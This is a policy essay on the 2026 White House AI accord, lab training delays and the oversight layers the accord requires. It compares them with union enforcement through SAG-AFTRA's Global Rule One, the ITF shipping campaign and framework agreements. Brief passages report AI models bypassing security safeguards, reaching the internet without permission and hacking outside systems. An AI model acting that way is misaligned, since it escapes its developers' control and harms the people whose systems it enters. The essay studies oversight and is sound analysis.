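On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump hosted AI executives for lunch, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi, then circulated a draft. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped gather support, and administration officials helped shape the text.

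The text takes up one page, with a second for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
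2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangements, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them regardless.

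None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. A lab could double its rate of progress and still fully comply, as long as it monitored its models and had someone check the monitoring. Amodei later described the White House Accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators, but the resemblance is loose because an external auditor need not work on site or see daily work as an employee does.

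The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. All six signatories are American, so the White House Accord has a narrower reach than the Seoul commitments.

Trump called the document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. It contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that no public authority will receive the reports or impose sanctions. If an auditor finds that a lab's controls have failed, the finding goes to a committee of that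 lab's own board. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can also define the scope and scale of their oversight.

According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, signatories Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility. The same day, while Altman was presenting products designed to make AI more independent, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report showed why outside checks might matter. A separate safety team with a direct line to the board might have given such warnings a better chance of being acted on.

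### The first deadlines

The September text gave no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
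| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

None of these deadlines has arrived yet. The dates should make some failures easier to spot, such as not hiring an auditor by the end of December. Quality will be harder to judge. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that only has to "aim" to hold a board meeting could miss the January date without strictly breaking its promise. The commitments also remain voluntary.

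### What the labs did with their own models

In August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra because of its cybersecurity threshold. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that such delays put them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's decision shows that a lab will sometimes accept that disadvantage, at least when one of its own models has just escaped its control.

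The pace of releases remained high, and Anthropic and OpenAI were offering customers more capable models than ever two months after their leaders had agreed to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record score on an index that combines many benchmarks, above the earlier trend. It soon found that Astra roughly matched that score.

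Anthropic had also sped up its development. At Anthropic's invitation, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. In the autumn, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the company's model weights, and said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

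Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This may matter more than the January date, because a lab that keeps its best researchers on capabilities during a delay could later make up much of the lost time.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay covers only the pre-training of one model. Other research and development can continue, and customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models. A company that improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago can lose six weeks and still make more progress over the year than it did the year before.

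Amodei called the delay substantial, given how close the labs are to one another. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading isn't enough to tell why people bought the shares, but the rise doesn't support the fear that markets will punish any lab that slows down.

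Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei described this as a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model while they wait. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by about 15% at most.

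Later on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. They wrote that AI development must preserve people's freedom and humanity's control over its future. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time. Their limits would restrict what a model can do, while Anthropic's waiting period restricts how quickly one model can help produce another. A lab could follow either rule while breaking the other, so the companies would still need to agree on what to slow down.

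### Did the labs promise one another anything?

Public agreement, parallel action and a reciprocal commitment can all look like an industry slowing down together. Labs agree publicly when their leaders say slowing down would be wise. They act in parallel when each takes a step that it chose independently and can reverse on its own. Under a reciprocal commitment, each lab's duty depends on the others keeping theirs. For example, three labs could each promise not to begin a training run before March as long as the other two also waited, with evaluators to confirm that they had. If one started early, the others would be free to start too.

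The labs' record in 2026 shows public agreement and some parallel action, but no reciprocal commitment. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a direction on 12 September. OpenAI and Anthropic later delayed training at different times and for different reasons, and neither made its delay depend on the other's. Amodei described Anthropic's measures as "voluntary and unilateral". When Gangwar (2026) covered the postponement in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, it was an open question whether any other company would do the same.

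Six rivals signed the same page of the White House Accord and later accepted the same deadlines. This makes the accord look more like a mutual promise, but the companies made six similar promises to the White House and the public rather than to each other. If Meta failed to hire an auditor, Google's obligations would not change, and Google would have no claim against Meta. The companies' regular meetings could lead to something stronger, but so far they have agreed only to discuss standards.

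Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes some of its promises to delay depend on what rivals do. However, no rival has promised anything in return, and Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold. These promises protect Anthropic from falling too far behind a careless competitor but give the competitor little reason to be more careful.

Unilateral steps could still spread without a pact. Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to accept embedded evaluators is a small piece of evidence for this view. But a lab gives up much less by accepting evaluators than by accepting a long delay, and a practice that helps with hiring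 may spread when a slower training schedule would not. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to advance capabilities as well as safety, because Amodei's strategy works best for the company in the lead.

In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to require much of what the labs had not promised one another. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The pacing rule would block a company from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. Under a federal law, American labs would not have to trust one another's promises, but the law would not limit how fast Chinese labs could train.

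## How do unions enforce one rule in many countries?

Labour law also mostly applies only within national borders, and unions have dealt with that problem for decades. Film producers can shoot in countries where the American actors' union has no legal powers, and shipowners can register their ships where the rules are loosest. The actors' union responded with a rule for its own members, while the seafarers' unions wrote one for shipping companies and got dockers to help enforce it.

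### A rule for actors rather than producers

SAG-AFTRA's current Global Rule One bars members from working, or agreeing to work, for "any employer who has not executed a basic minimum agreement with the union". This agreement is a contract that sets the lowest pay and conditions a producer may offer. The rule covers work such as films, scripted television and commercials, and the union's board can extend it to other kinds of work. Members must check for themselves that a producer has signed, and if in doubt, they should assume the rule applies.

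An actors' union with legal powers in one country can enforce a rule in every country because the whole duty falls on the actor. A producer in Prague who has no agreement with SAG-AFTRA breaks no rule by hiring one of its members, and the union needs no authority under Czech law to punish that member at home.

For most of its history, until 1 May 2002, the union enforced the rule only on productions shot in the United States, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Global Rule One* (2013), a notice to members. The union was then the Screen Actors Guild (SAG), which merged with the broadcasters' union AFTRA in 2012. Producers had been moving work to Canada, Mexico, Australia and elsewhere to save money. Producers who sign a union contract pay into the guild's pension and health fund, so an actor who takes a non-union job also costs other members money. UPI reported the guild's estimate that members' jobs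 abroad without union contracts had cost the fund $23 million since 1996 and would cost it another $35.8 million over the next five years.

About a week before the change, Nick Counter, president of the Alliance of Motion Picture & Television Producers (AMPTP), objected in a letter to the talent agents' association. He argued that enforcing the rule abroad "violates the AMPTP/SAG agreement and is unenforceable", and asked agents not to help the guild do it. The guild's executive director, Robert Pisano, replied that the rule was consistent with the agreement. He accused the producers of threatening agents with lawsuits to make them betray their clients.

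The guild went ahead with its plan, and the union still applies the rule worldwide. If Counter meant that the guild could not carry out the plan, he was wrong. This does not settle whether the guild broke the contract.

### Why producers sign

Producers sign because they want the guild's actors. The guild had 98,000 members in 2002, and its advertisements for the rule listed hundreds of well-known supporters, including Harrison Ford and Clint Eastwood. A producer can find a crew and minor actors in Toronto without the guild's help, but a film may depend on its star to attract financing and an audience.

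The stars had the least to gain personally from refusing non-union work. Wendie Malick, a television actor who often worked in Canada, said she was treated well there but that less prominent actors could suffer abuse without a union contract. Producers could not replace the stars, so the stars' refusal gave bargaining power to actors who were replaceable.

A year after the change, the guild called it a success. Screen Daily reported the guild's claim that its terms had covered more than 100 foreign films that "may not have" been covered otherwise. Sixty were in Canada, 12 in Britain and more than 30 elsewhere, including China, India and South Africa.

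The words "may not have" matter because the figure does not prove that the rule caused anyone to sign. Some of those producers might have signed anyway. The guild's claim includes no count of similar films from the year before, and it leaves out producers who avoided the rule by casting local actors and members who quietly worked without a contract. Still, the guild had shown that producers in many countries would accept its terms.

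### From a warning to a punishment

In May 2018 SAG-AFTRA warned members about *Paper Empire*, a series that Inner Circle Films was making without a union contract. Members who worked on it before the producers signed would break Global Rule One and could face discipline.

The union now usually calls such a warning a "do not work" notice. SAG-AFTRA's online list, *Global Rule One*, has seven warnings from 2018 to 2024. It also records that the union withdrew its notice for *The Peppermint Twist* in July 2024, probably because the producer had reached an agreement with the union. A notice therefore puts pressure on both the actors and the producer, who may lose cast members.

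If a member had taken a part in *Paper Empire* anyway, the union would first have had to find out. It asks members to report colleagues who break the rule and promises not to reveal an informant's name to the accused without permission.

Discipline then takes several steps, as SAG-AFTRA explained in 2021 when it charged Donald Trump, a member, over the attack on the US Capitol. The national board first decided whether there was probable cause. The union said federal labour law and its own constitution allowed a penalty only if a separate disciplinary committee held a hearing and found the member guilty. Trump resigned before any hearing, and the board barred him from rejoining.

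In a Global Rule One case, the actor appears before a disciplinary review committee or a trial board of fellow members. The guild's general counsel told Backstage's *Actors' Rule*, an advice column, that a trial board could impose any penalty from a reprimand to expulsion. A sexual harassment case, though not brought under Global Rule One, gives some idea of the size of fines. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the union had censured an actor for serious misconduct after a complaint and fined him $6,000, and had offered to halve the fine if he completed an online training course.

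It is hard to tell how often the union punishes actors for non-union work. The Backstage columnist tried to interview someone punished under the rule but could not find anyone. The columnist suggested that few members broke the rule, or that those who did were too ashamed to talk. The union may also catch few of the members who break it.

### Members who break the rule

Anonymous surveys by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) support the third explanation, at least for voice work. In *The State of Voiceover* (2024), 309 full members of SAG-AFTRA admitted doing non-union work that a union contract should have covered. In the 2026 edition, 154 admitted doing "unsanctioned non-union work".

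NAVA received 1,798 responses in 2024 and 1,379 in 2026 but does not say how many came from full union members. The 154 are at least 11% of the full members who responded in 2026, because there cannot have been more than 1,379 of those members. The same calculation gives at least 17% for 2024.

Neither percentage describes the whole union. NAVA recruited respondents through social media, Facebook groups for voice actors and its own contact list, so people chose whether to take part. Members with a grievance against the union may have been keener to answer, while those who feared discipline may have stayed away or lied. The lower number in 2026 doesn't show that behaviour improved, because the sample and the question's wording had changed, and both versions asked whether a member had ever broken the rule. With the new wording, NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2025) counted 254 members who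 had.

Respondents in 2026 explained that non-union work was more plentiful and paid better, and that they did not want to lose regular non-union clients. Some complained of too few union jobs in regional and foreign-language markets. Voice actors are also less likely to be caught than screen actors, since a voice in a training video may have no face or name attached. In a column for the union, Mel Mackaron mocked members who thought that an extra $50 or $100 would hurt nobody and that they would probably get away with it, though they may often be right about getting away with it.

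### Leaving the union but keeping the work

US law also gives performers a legal way out, known as "financial core" status, in which they resign full membership but continue to work under union contracts. The National Right to Work Foundation, which campaigns against compulsory union fees, says the union can require these performers to pay no more than the equivalent of its dues. Those who object to paying the full amount need pay only the part that covers bargaining and running the contracts. Producers cannot lawfully refuse to hire someone for not being a member.

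Global Rule One binds only members, so a performer with financial core status can also take non-union jobs without fear of discipline. In return, the performer gives up the right to vote in the union or hold office.

The same law weakens the union's heaviest penalty, because an actor whom it expels can still legally work on union productions. In practice, an expelled actor may still have trouble getting hired. According to Backstage's *Risky Business*, most big Hollywood producers hire only performers who are in the union or about to join. Members also have a reason to prefer union work because, with some exceptions, they must earn at least $27,000 a year from it to qualify for the union's health insurance. These benefits probably keep more actors loyal than the threat of a hearing does. The union can withstand losing some members to financial core as long as the actors whom producers most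 want stay.

### Flags of convenience

The owner of a merchant ship must register it in a country, which is then responsible for safety and crew welfare on board. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and the country whose flag it flies, but many registries accept ships that have none. ITF's *Flags of Convenience* defines a flag of convenience as the flag of a country other than the owner's. The registry earns fees, while the owner gets low taxes, loose supervision and freedom to hire the cheapest crew from any country.

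The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global federation of more than 730 unions, traces flags of convenience to the 1920s, when an American shipping line used Panama's flag to get around Prohibition. By 2025 the ITF counted 48 flag-of-convenience registries. Shipping companies have already moved their registrations abroad to avoid regulation, as people fear AI companies will do with their operations.

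A national union can do little about a ship with a Greek owner, a Liberian flag and a Filipino crew. But the ship still has to load and unload, and dockers have strong unions in many of the ports it uses. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has relied on those unions in its campaign since 1948. Its inspectors go aboard, talk to the crew and compare the payroll with what the owner owes. If the ship has no ITF agreement, the inspector asks the owner to sign one. If the owner won't sign, dockers may refuse to handle the cargo, and the owner loses money while the ship sits in port.

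Ships whose owners signed an agreement with the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) received a "blue certificate" that protected them from boycotts, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. A week of action in European ports in 1997 produced 32 agreements with German owners.

The most common kind of agreement comes from the International Bargaining Forum, where the ITF and associations of shipowners negotiate a framework every two years. National unions then settle local details. Owners outside those associations can sign a "total crew cost" agreement, which the ITF must approve and a union from the owner's or the crew's country must sign. Both kinds legally bind the employer, and each seafarer's contract includes the terms. An inspector who finds that the owner has underpaid the crew can claim the difference as back pay.

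This system took decades to build. For more than twenty years the unions relied on occasional boycotts, with little lasting effect. They began appointing inspectors in 1971, but the inspectors' aims differed from country to country, and owners sometimes took the back pay away from the crew once the ship had sailed. The campaign grew substantially only after the ITF had trained the inspectors, spread them more widely and given them shared records. The share of flag-of-convenience ships with agreements rose from under 8% in 1990 to over 30% in 2000, and the first industry-wide pay deal followed in 2001.

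In 2025, 15,663 agreements were in force, of which 14,407 covered ships under flags of convenience. The share of these ships with an agreement is unclear because the ITF has given inconsistent figures for how many there are. ITF's *Seafarer abandonment crisis* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the world's 100,000 merchant ships fly these flags, which would mean that nearly half have an agreement. A few months earlier, the ITF (2025) put the proportion at over half the fleet, which would mean that fewer than three in ten do. In an ITF presentation, Saunders put overall coverage at 42%.

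### What the inspectors recover

The ITF had 130 inspectors in 2025, working in more than 109 ports in 55 countries. They carried out over 9,000 inspections of flag-of-convenience ships and recovered more than $45.2 million in unpaid wages. In 2024 they recovered $58.1 million, according to MarineLink (2025). The fall could mean that owners paid more of the wages they owed, or that inspectors recovered less of what went unpaid.

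About 70% of the money recovered in 2025, $31.8 million, came from 4,074 inspections of ships without an ITF agreement. That is roughly $7,800 per inspection, compared with about $2,700 for ships with an agreement. Agreements may well make owners pay properly, but owners who already do so may also be more willing to sign. Either way, the inspectors recovered money from companies that had never accepted the ITF's rules.

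The inspectors check ships routinely as well as when crews ask them to, which matters because many seafarers are too afraid of losing future work to complain. ITF figures released in November 2023 included 5,740 routine inspections and 1,559 that crews had requested.

The threat of delay works only on owners who want to keep trading. Others abandon their ships and leave the crews without wages, supplies or a way home. The ITF counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025, the most on record, and 82% of the ships flew flags of convenience. The record may partly reflect better reporting, since the ITF reported 400 of the 410 cases. Owners owed the seafarers $25.8 million, of which the ITF recovered $16.5 million. The head of the ITF's inspectorate told MarineLink that it was often impossible even to identify the owner.

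Other owners avoid the system altogether by running ships that never go to ports like Rotterdam, where a boycott could threaten them. Euronews (2026) linked the rise in abandonment partly to the shadow fleet, ships with obscure ownership and poor insurance that often carry sanctioned oil. Gambia's registry had no tankers in 2023 and more than 35 by early 2025, according to Nautilus Federation's *How the ITF's FOC campaign supports seafarers* (2026). Research found that 99% of those tankers were under sanctions or suspected of carrying sanctioned cargo.

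Shipowners can also look for a cheaper agreement. The ITF accuses the International Seafarers' Union, based in Slovenia, of being a sham union that works with a company selling anti-union services to shipowners. Eleen Marine, which bought these services, left four Indian seafarers unpaid on a ship off Nigeria from June 2025. If AI labs had to show customers or suppliers that they had accepted a safety standard, some would probably look for an undemanding one.

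### The Viking case

A dispute over one ferry showed the legal limits on what the ITF could do. The Finnish company Viking Line ran the *Rosella* between Helsinki and Tallinn at a loss because its Estonian competitors paid lower wages. In October 2003 Viking told the Finnish Seamen's Union that it planned to register the ship abroad and hire a cheaper crew. Under ITF policy, only unions in the owner's country could negotiate for a ship's crew, whatever flag the ship flew. At the Finnish union's request, the ITF asked all its member unions not to negotiate with Viking.

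An Estonian union could have won jobs for its members by making a deal. None did, out of solidarity and because the ITF could punish any union that did. Each union had a reason to undercut the others, much as each AI lab has a reason to carry on while its rivals slow down.

The Finnish union then threatened to strike. It demanded that Viking keep Finnish employment terms on board even under a new flag, which would have made changing the flag pointless. Viking gave in on the day the strike was due to start. But Estonia joined the European Union in May 2004, and that August Viking sued in London, where the ITF has its headquarters.

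A judge ordered the ITF to withdraw its request to the other unions, but the Court of Appeal lifted the order and referred the case to the EU's highest court. *Viking v International Transport Workers' Federation*, a briefing from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), sets out the unions' main argument, which was that the EU's rules on free movement bound governments and that a strike lawful in Finland could not break them.

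The European Court of Justice disagreed in December 2007. In *International Transport Workers’ Federation and Finnish Seamen’s Union v Viking Line ABP*, it recognised the right to strike as fundamental, but held that a company could go to court against a union to enforce its own right to set up business in another EU country. The judges reasoned that private organisations could otherwise rebuild barriers that governments had removed.

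A union could still restrict that right to protect workers, but only if their jobs or conditions were under serious threat. The action also had to suit its purpose and go no further than necessary, so a court had to ask whether the union had first tried less restrictive methods. The judges left the British court to apply this test to the Finnish strike.

The judges were stricter about the general policy of the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF). They accepted that protecting seafarers' conditions was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the ITF could not justify preventing owners from registering ships outside their own country. They noted that the policy required the ITF to organise action whenever a member union asked, even if the new flag's country protected workers better than the old one.

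The campaign continued after the judgment, and the number of flag-of-convenience ships with ITF agreements has more than doubled since the early 2000s. The judgment concerned moves between EU countries, so it matters more for an owner moving a ship to Malta than to Panama. Within the EU, unions now have to show that a particular move threatens workers, and cannot rely on a general objection to foreign flags.

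Labs that tried to stop a rival from moving its research to another EU country would be in a weaker legal position than the unions were. The unions could invoke a fundamental right and had exemptions from antitrust law that companies lack, yet they still had to justify their actions.

### What does a lab need as much?

| Test | Global Rule One | Flags-of-convenience campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Full members of one union, anywhere in the world | Owners who sign, and others whose ships use ports where unions can act |
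| Detection | Screen credits and reports from colleagues | Visits by inspectors, payroll checks and complaints from crews |
| Sanction | Anything from a reprimand to expulsion | Back pay and costly delays in port |
| Exit | Financial core status, which lets a performer keep working | Ports with weak unions, a rival agreement or abandoning the ship |

The ITF's rule is stronger than the actors' rule on three of the four tests, because the ITF can reach outsiders, look for breaches itself and make them expensive. Both rules are weak on the fourth test, exit. The labs' commitments reach no further than the actors' rule and lack its main strength, which is that outsiders want to hire the union's members.

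Researchers are the closest thing in AI to film stars because they are scarce and labs compete fiercely for them. Some of the most senior researchers signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. Researchers could adopt their own version of Rule One and refuse to work for any lab that had not, for example, accepted embedded evaluators. Such a rule would need no law or agreement between companies, and it could apply to members in any country.

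But the signatories did not promise to refuse any work. Researchers have no industry-wide union to organise a refusal or support those who lose their jobs. A lab could also offer a defector far more than the $50 or $100 that tempts an actor. The rule would have little effect on Chinese labs unless many of their researchers joined. And if labs automate AI research, as the signatories feared, a refusal to work will put much less pressure on them just as the danger grows. AI researchers may also have only a few years to build a system like the one that took the seafarers decades.

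Chips and cloud services are more like ports, because a lab cannot train a frontier model without computing power and few companies can supply enough of it. Whoever controls a chokepoint also needs a reason to use it. Dockers help seafarers partly out of solidarity, but they also gain from a stronger ITF, which supports their own strikes and helps them stop shipping companies from giving dock work to crews. A chip maker, by contrast, would lose a sale if it refused to supply a careless lab.

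## What do agreements between unions and multinationals achieve, and what does arbitration add?

Dockers can hold up a foreign ship, but a German union has no similar power over a German company's factory in Alabama. Global union federations have therefore asked multinationals to promise to respect the same basic rights wherever they operate. Some of these promises have changed how local managers behave, while others are barely known outside headquarters. After a building full of clothing factories collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, unions got brands to accept much tougher terms, including independent inspections and binding arbitration. In binding arbitration, a private tribunal settles a dispute, and courts in most countries will enforce its decision.

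### How a framework agreement works

A global union federation signs a framework agreement with the company, but the negotiations are often led by unions in the company's home country or by its works council, a body that employees elect to represent them inside the firm. At the end of 2020, 132 agreements were in force at 104 companies, most of them based in Europe, according to Haipeter, Helfen and Rosenbohm's chapter in *Industrial relations and due diligence* (2025). The book is published by ITCILO, the training centre of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Another chapter puts the number of multinationals at 82,000, so only about one in 800 has an agreement.

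Most agreements draw on the rights that the ILO considers fundamental. *Enforcing Workers' Rights against State and Corporate Actors in International Law* (Bueno and Landau, 2026) lists five: freedom to organise and bargain collectively, a safe workplace, and freedom from forced labour, child labour and discrimination. The ILO can investigate a government that violates these rights, but its procedures do not apply to companies. A framework agreement partly makes up for this, because the company itself promises to respect these rights.

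Agreements differ in how far they cover suppliers. Some apply only to the company's own employees. Others require the company to inform its suppliers of the standards, or to use its "best efforts" where it lacks direct control. A few extend the same standards to contractors and subcontractors.

The French energy company EDF has one of the clearer complaint procedures, set out in its agreement for 2025–2030. If managers at a foreign subsidiary punish workers for joining a union, the workers' representatives first raise the matter with local management. If that fails, they take it to the national level and then to a group-wide committee of management and unions. The parties can try mediation and, as a last resort, go to the court that covers EDF's registered office. Wolters Kluwer's *Social Dialogue as Economic Security*, which describes this procedure, cautions that it does not guarantee enforcement.

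Most agreements have no such last resort. Haipeter and colleagues say unions cannot enforce framework agreements through courts or strikes, while Wolters Kluwer calls the agreements' legal status uncertain. EDF's clause suggests that "uncertain" is the safer description. No international law settles whether an agreement covering 50 countries is a contract, whose law governs it, or whether a worker can sue under it. A union with a weak agreement therefore has to persuade the company to keep its word.

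### Four companies in the United States

The United States is a good place to test whether a European company's promise reaches its subsidiaries, because employers there can operate without unions fairly easily. In *Translating European Labor Relations Practices to the United States*, Helfen, Schüßler and Stevis (2016) followed four anonymous multinationals there, two Swedish and two German. They conducted 41 interviews and checked them against agreements, labour board records and local news.

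| Company | Who is covered | How the parties handle complaints | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish paper maker | Operations it controls; "best efforts" elsewhere | Formal procedure and regular reviews | The union organised an Arizona plant in 2007 and won a collective agreement in New York in 2009 |
| Swedish builder | All subsidiaries; weaker terms for contractors | A joint group meets twice a year; arbitration is possible | Headquarters intervened in disputes in Florida and California |
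| German rubber maker | Direct employees only | Annual meetings; otherwise unspecified | Local managers resisted the unions |
| German builder | Employees and contractors | Informally, often by telephone | It ended one supplier's contract over a violation, but its headquarters seldom overruled large subsidiaries |

An agreement with broad coverage does little for workers if local managers don't know about it. The German builder's agreement covered the most people on paper but had the loosest procedure. When unions and managers met in 2006 to discuss implementing it, the head of the American subsidiary acted as if he had never heard of it, and the global chief executive had to remind him.

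Helfen and colleagues attribute the differences to the companies' home-country unions. Swedish unions represent workers from the shop floor to the boardroom, and about 68% of Swedish employees were union members in 2008, compared with about 20% of German employees. The paper maker's union rejected the company's draft code of conduct in 2003 and demanded a framework agreement that would "close the door on union busting". It then helped American unions use the agreement.

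German companies deal with both unions and works councils, so managers can choose the more accommodating partner. The head of the rubber maker's works council wanted the agreement to include sanctions and a clear route for complaints. Management negotiated with the national union instead, which accepted a weaker text because it thought the alternative was no agreement at all. The company's owner later remarked, "We did not promise anything in the GFA beyond what we are already doing." (GFA stands for global framework agreement.)

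Even that weak text was useful to American unions. Together with Canadian unions and their global federation, they got the company to a meeting in 2008, where it agreed to add a promise to stay neutral while workers decided whether to unionise. But in 2013 its managers in Ohio tried to defeat a union by asking the labour board to count the votes of summer interns, though the union still won.

Four companies are too few to show that Swedish agreements generally work better, and Helfen and colleagues do not claim that they do. The paper maker had also signed a separate national agreement with its American union, which probably accounts for some of the gains. Neither Swedish company did as well in Colombia or Russia, where local unions had less opportunity to take part.

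### Regular checks and a committee with one job

An agreement's procedures can also affect what it achieves. *From words to action* (2026), an article in the labour journal *Transfer*, compares how 12 multinationals put their agreements into practice. The companies are apparently the same 12 that Haipeter, Helfen and Rosenbohm describe at greater length in the ITCILO volume, using 81 interviews with managers, unions and works councils.

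Four of the companies left the handling of their agreements to existing bodies, which acted mainly when someone complained. At one of the four, a construction company with a one-page agreement, a complaint from abroad went through the global federation to the German union, which weighed it against its other business with the company. A union official admitted that the union would not raise such a case in the final phase of pay talks.

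Another four companies each set up a committee solely for their agreement, though these committees still mostly responded to complaints. A steel company's committee reviewed cases at least once a quarter and could visit the site of a dispute. Regular meetings with senior managers meant that complaints no longer had to be fitted into a works council's agenda.

The remaining four each had a dedicated committee and also did regular work that did not depend on complaints. At a pencil maker, managers and union officials audited every site every two years for two decades, except during the pandemic. The union officials asked workers about their pay rather than relying on documents, and when the auditors found managers in Peru obstructing a union, they tried to resolve the problem on the spot. A chemical company's committee visited sites each year. In Mexico, it found that worker representatives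 at two plants lacked basic resources, a problem they might never have reported through a complaints system.

Haipeter and colleagues conclude that agreements work best with both regular checks and a separate committee. But the companies that accepted such procedures may already have been more willing to treat workers well. The pencil maker had few enough sites to visit them all, which a larger company might not manage. The study excluded agreements with no visible activity, so it can't show how many of the 132 agreements made a difference.

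The chapter also describes an earlier study of the company ISS, where the global union UNI had left all checking to management. Nobody had reported a violation by the time of that study. A lack of reported violations is weak evidence of good conduct if only the company checks for them, and the same is true of an AI lab that reviews its own compliance.

### The unions' success stories and their limits

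IndustriALL, the global union federation for manufacturing, mining and energy, naturally takes a more favourable view. Its *When local struggles go global* (2025) describes a dispute at Siemens in India that had been unresolved for years. Under the company's framework agreement, IndustriALL and the German union IG Metall could take it to Siemens' global management and press for a solution. In a second Indian case, local union leaders and the company negotiated a settlement.

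This is the union's own account, and it omits the dates of the disputes and what the workers gained. But the way the agreement helped is plausible and fits the American cases. Workers in India had little influence over executives in Munich, while IG Metall dealt with those executives regularly. IndustriALL also credits agreements with safer equipment at an Airbus plant in Tunisia and with committees of local unions and company representatives that monitor H&M's suppliers.

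IndustriALL concedes that some companies break their promises and some local managers ignore them, but calls these cases exceptions. A year later it gave up on one of the best-known companies on its list. On 11 May 2026 its general secretary wrote to the head of Mercedes-Benz to withdraw from their agreement. IndustriALL had four complaints:

- Mercedes-Benz had not stayed neutral while workers tried to organise a union at its plant in Tuscaloosa, Alabama.
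- It had refused to discuss solutions constructively.
- In 2025 it had rewritten the agreement on its own without resolving the dispute.
- It continued to use law firms that specialise in opposing unions.

National law had achieved more than the agreement. Bloomberg Law's *Mercedes-Benz Settles Case Over Alleged Union-Busting in Alabama* (2026) reports that in March the company settled a case with the US labour board, promising among other things not to threaten to close the plant or move it to Mexico if workers chose a union. Under the framework agreement, IndustriALL could only withdraw its endorsement. That might embarrass a company that values its reputation, but it also ends the agreement that gave the union access to headquarters.

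A company can also ignore an agreement when it makes a major decision. In April 2026 the lift manufacturer KONE announced a deal that valued its rival TK Elevator at €29.4 billion. IndustriALL complained that unions had learned of the deal from the financial press, which it called a serious breach of a 2021 framework agreement. Unions threatened not to cooperate with the deal, and Wolters Kluwer describes the outcome as open.

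### After Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed five clothing factories, collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people and injuring about 2,500. Within three weeks global unions and clothing brands had drawn up the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh (the Bangladesh Accord). IndustriALL and UNI signed for the unions. About 220 brands eventually joined, most of them European, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*.

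The Bangladesh Accord was narrower than a framework agreement, since it dealt with fires and unsafe buildings in one country. But it bound many competing companies to the same rules, and it worked in a fixed order:

1. Each brand disclosed the factories in Bangladesh that supplied it.
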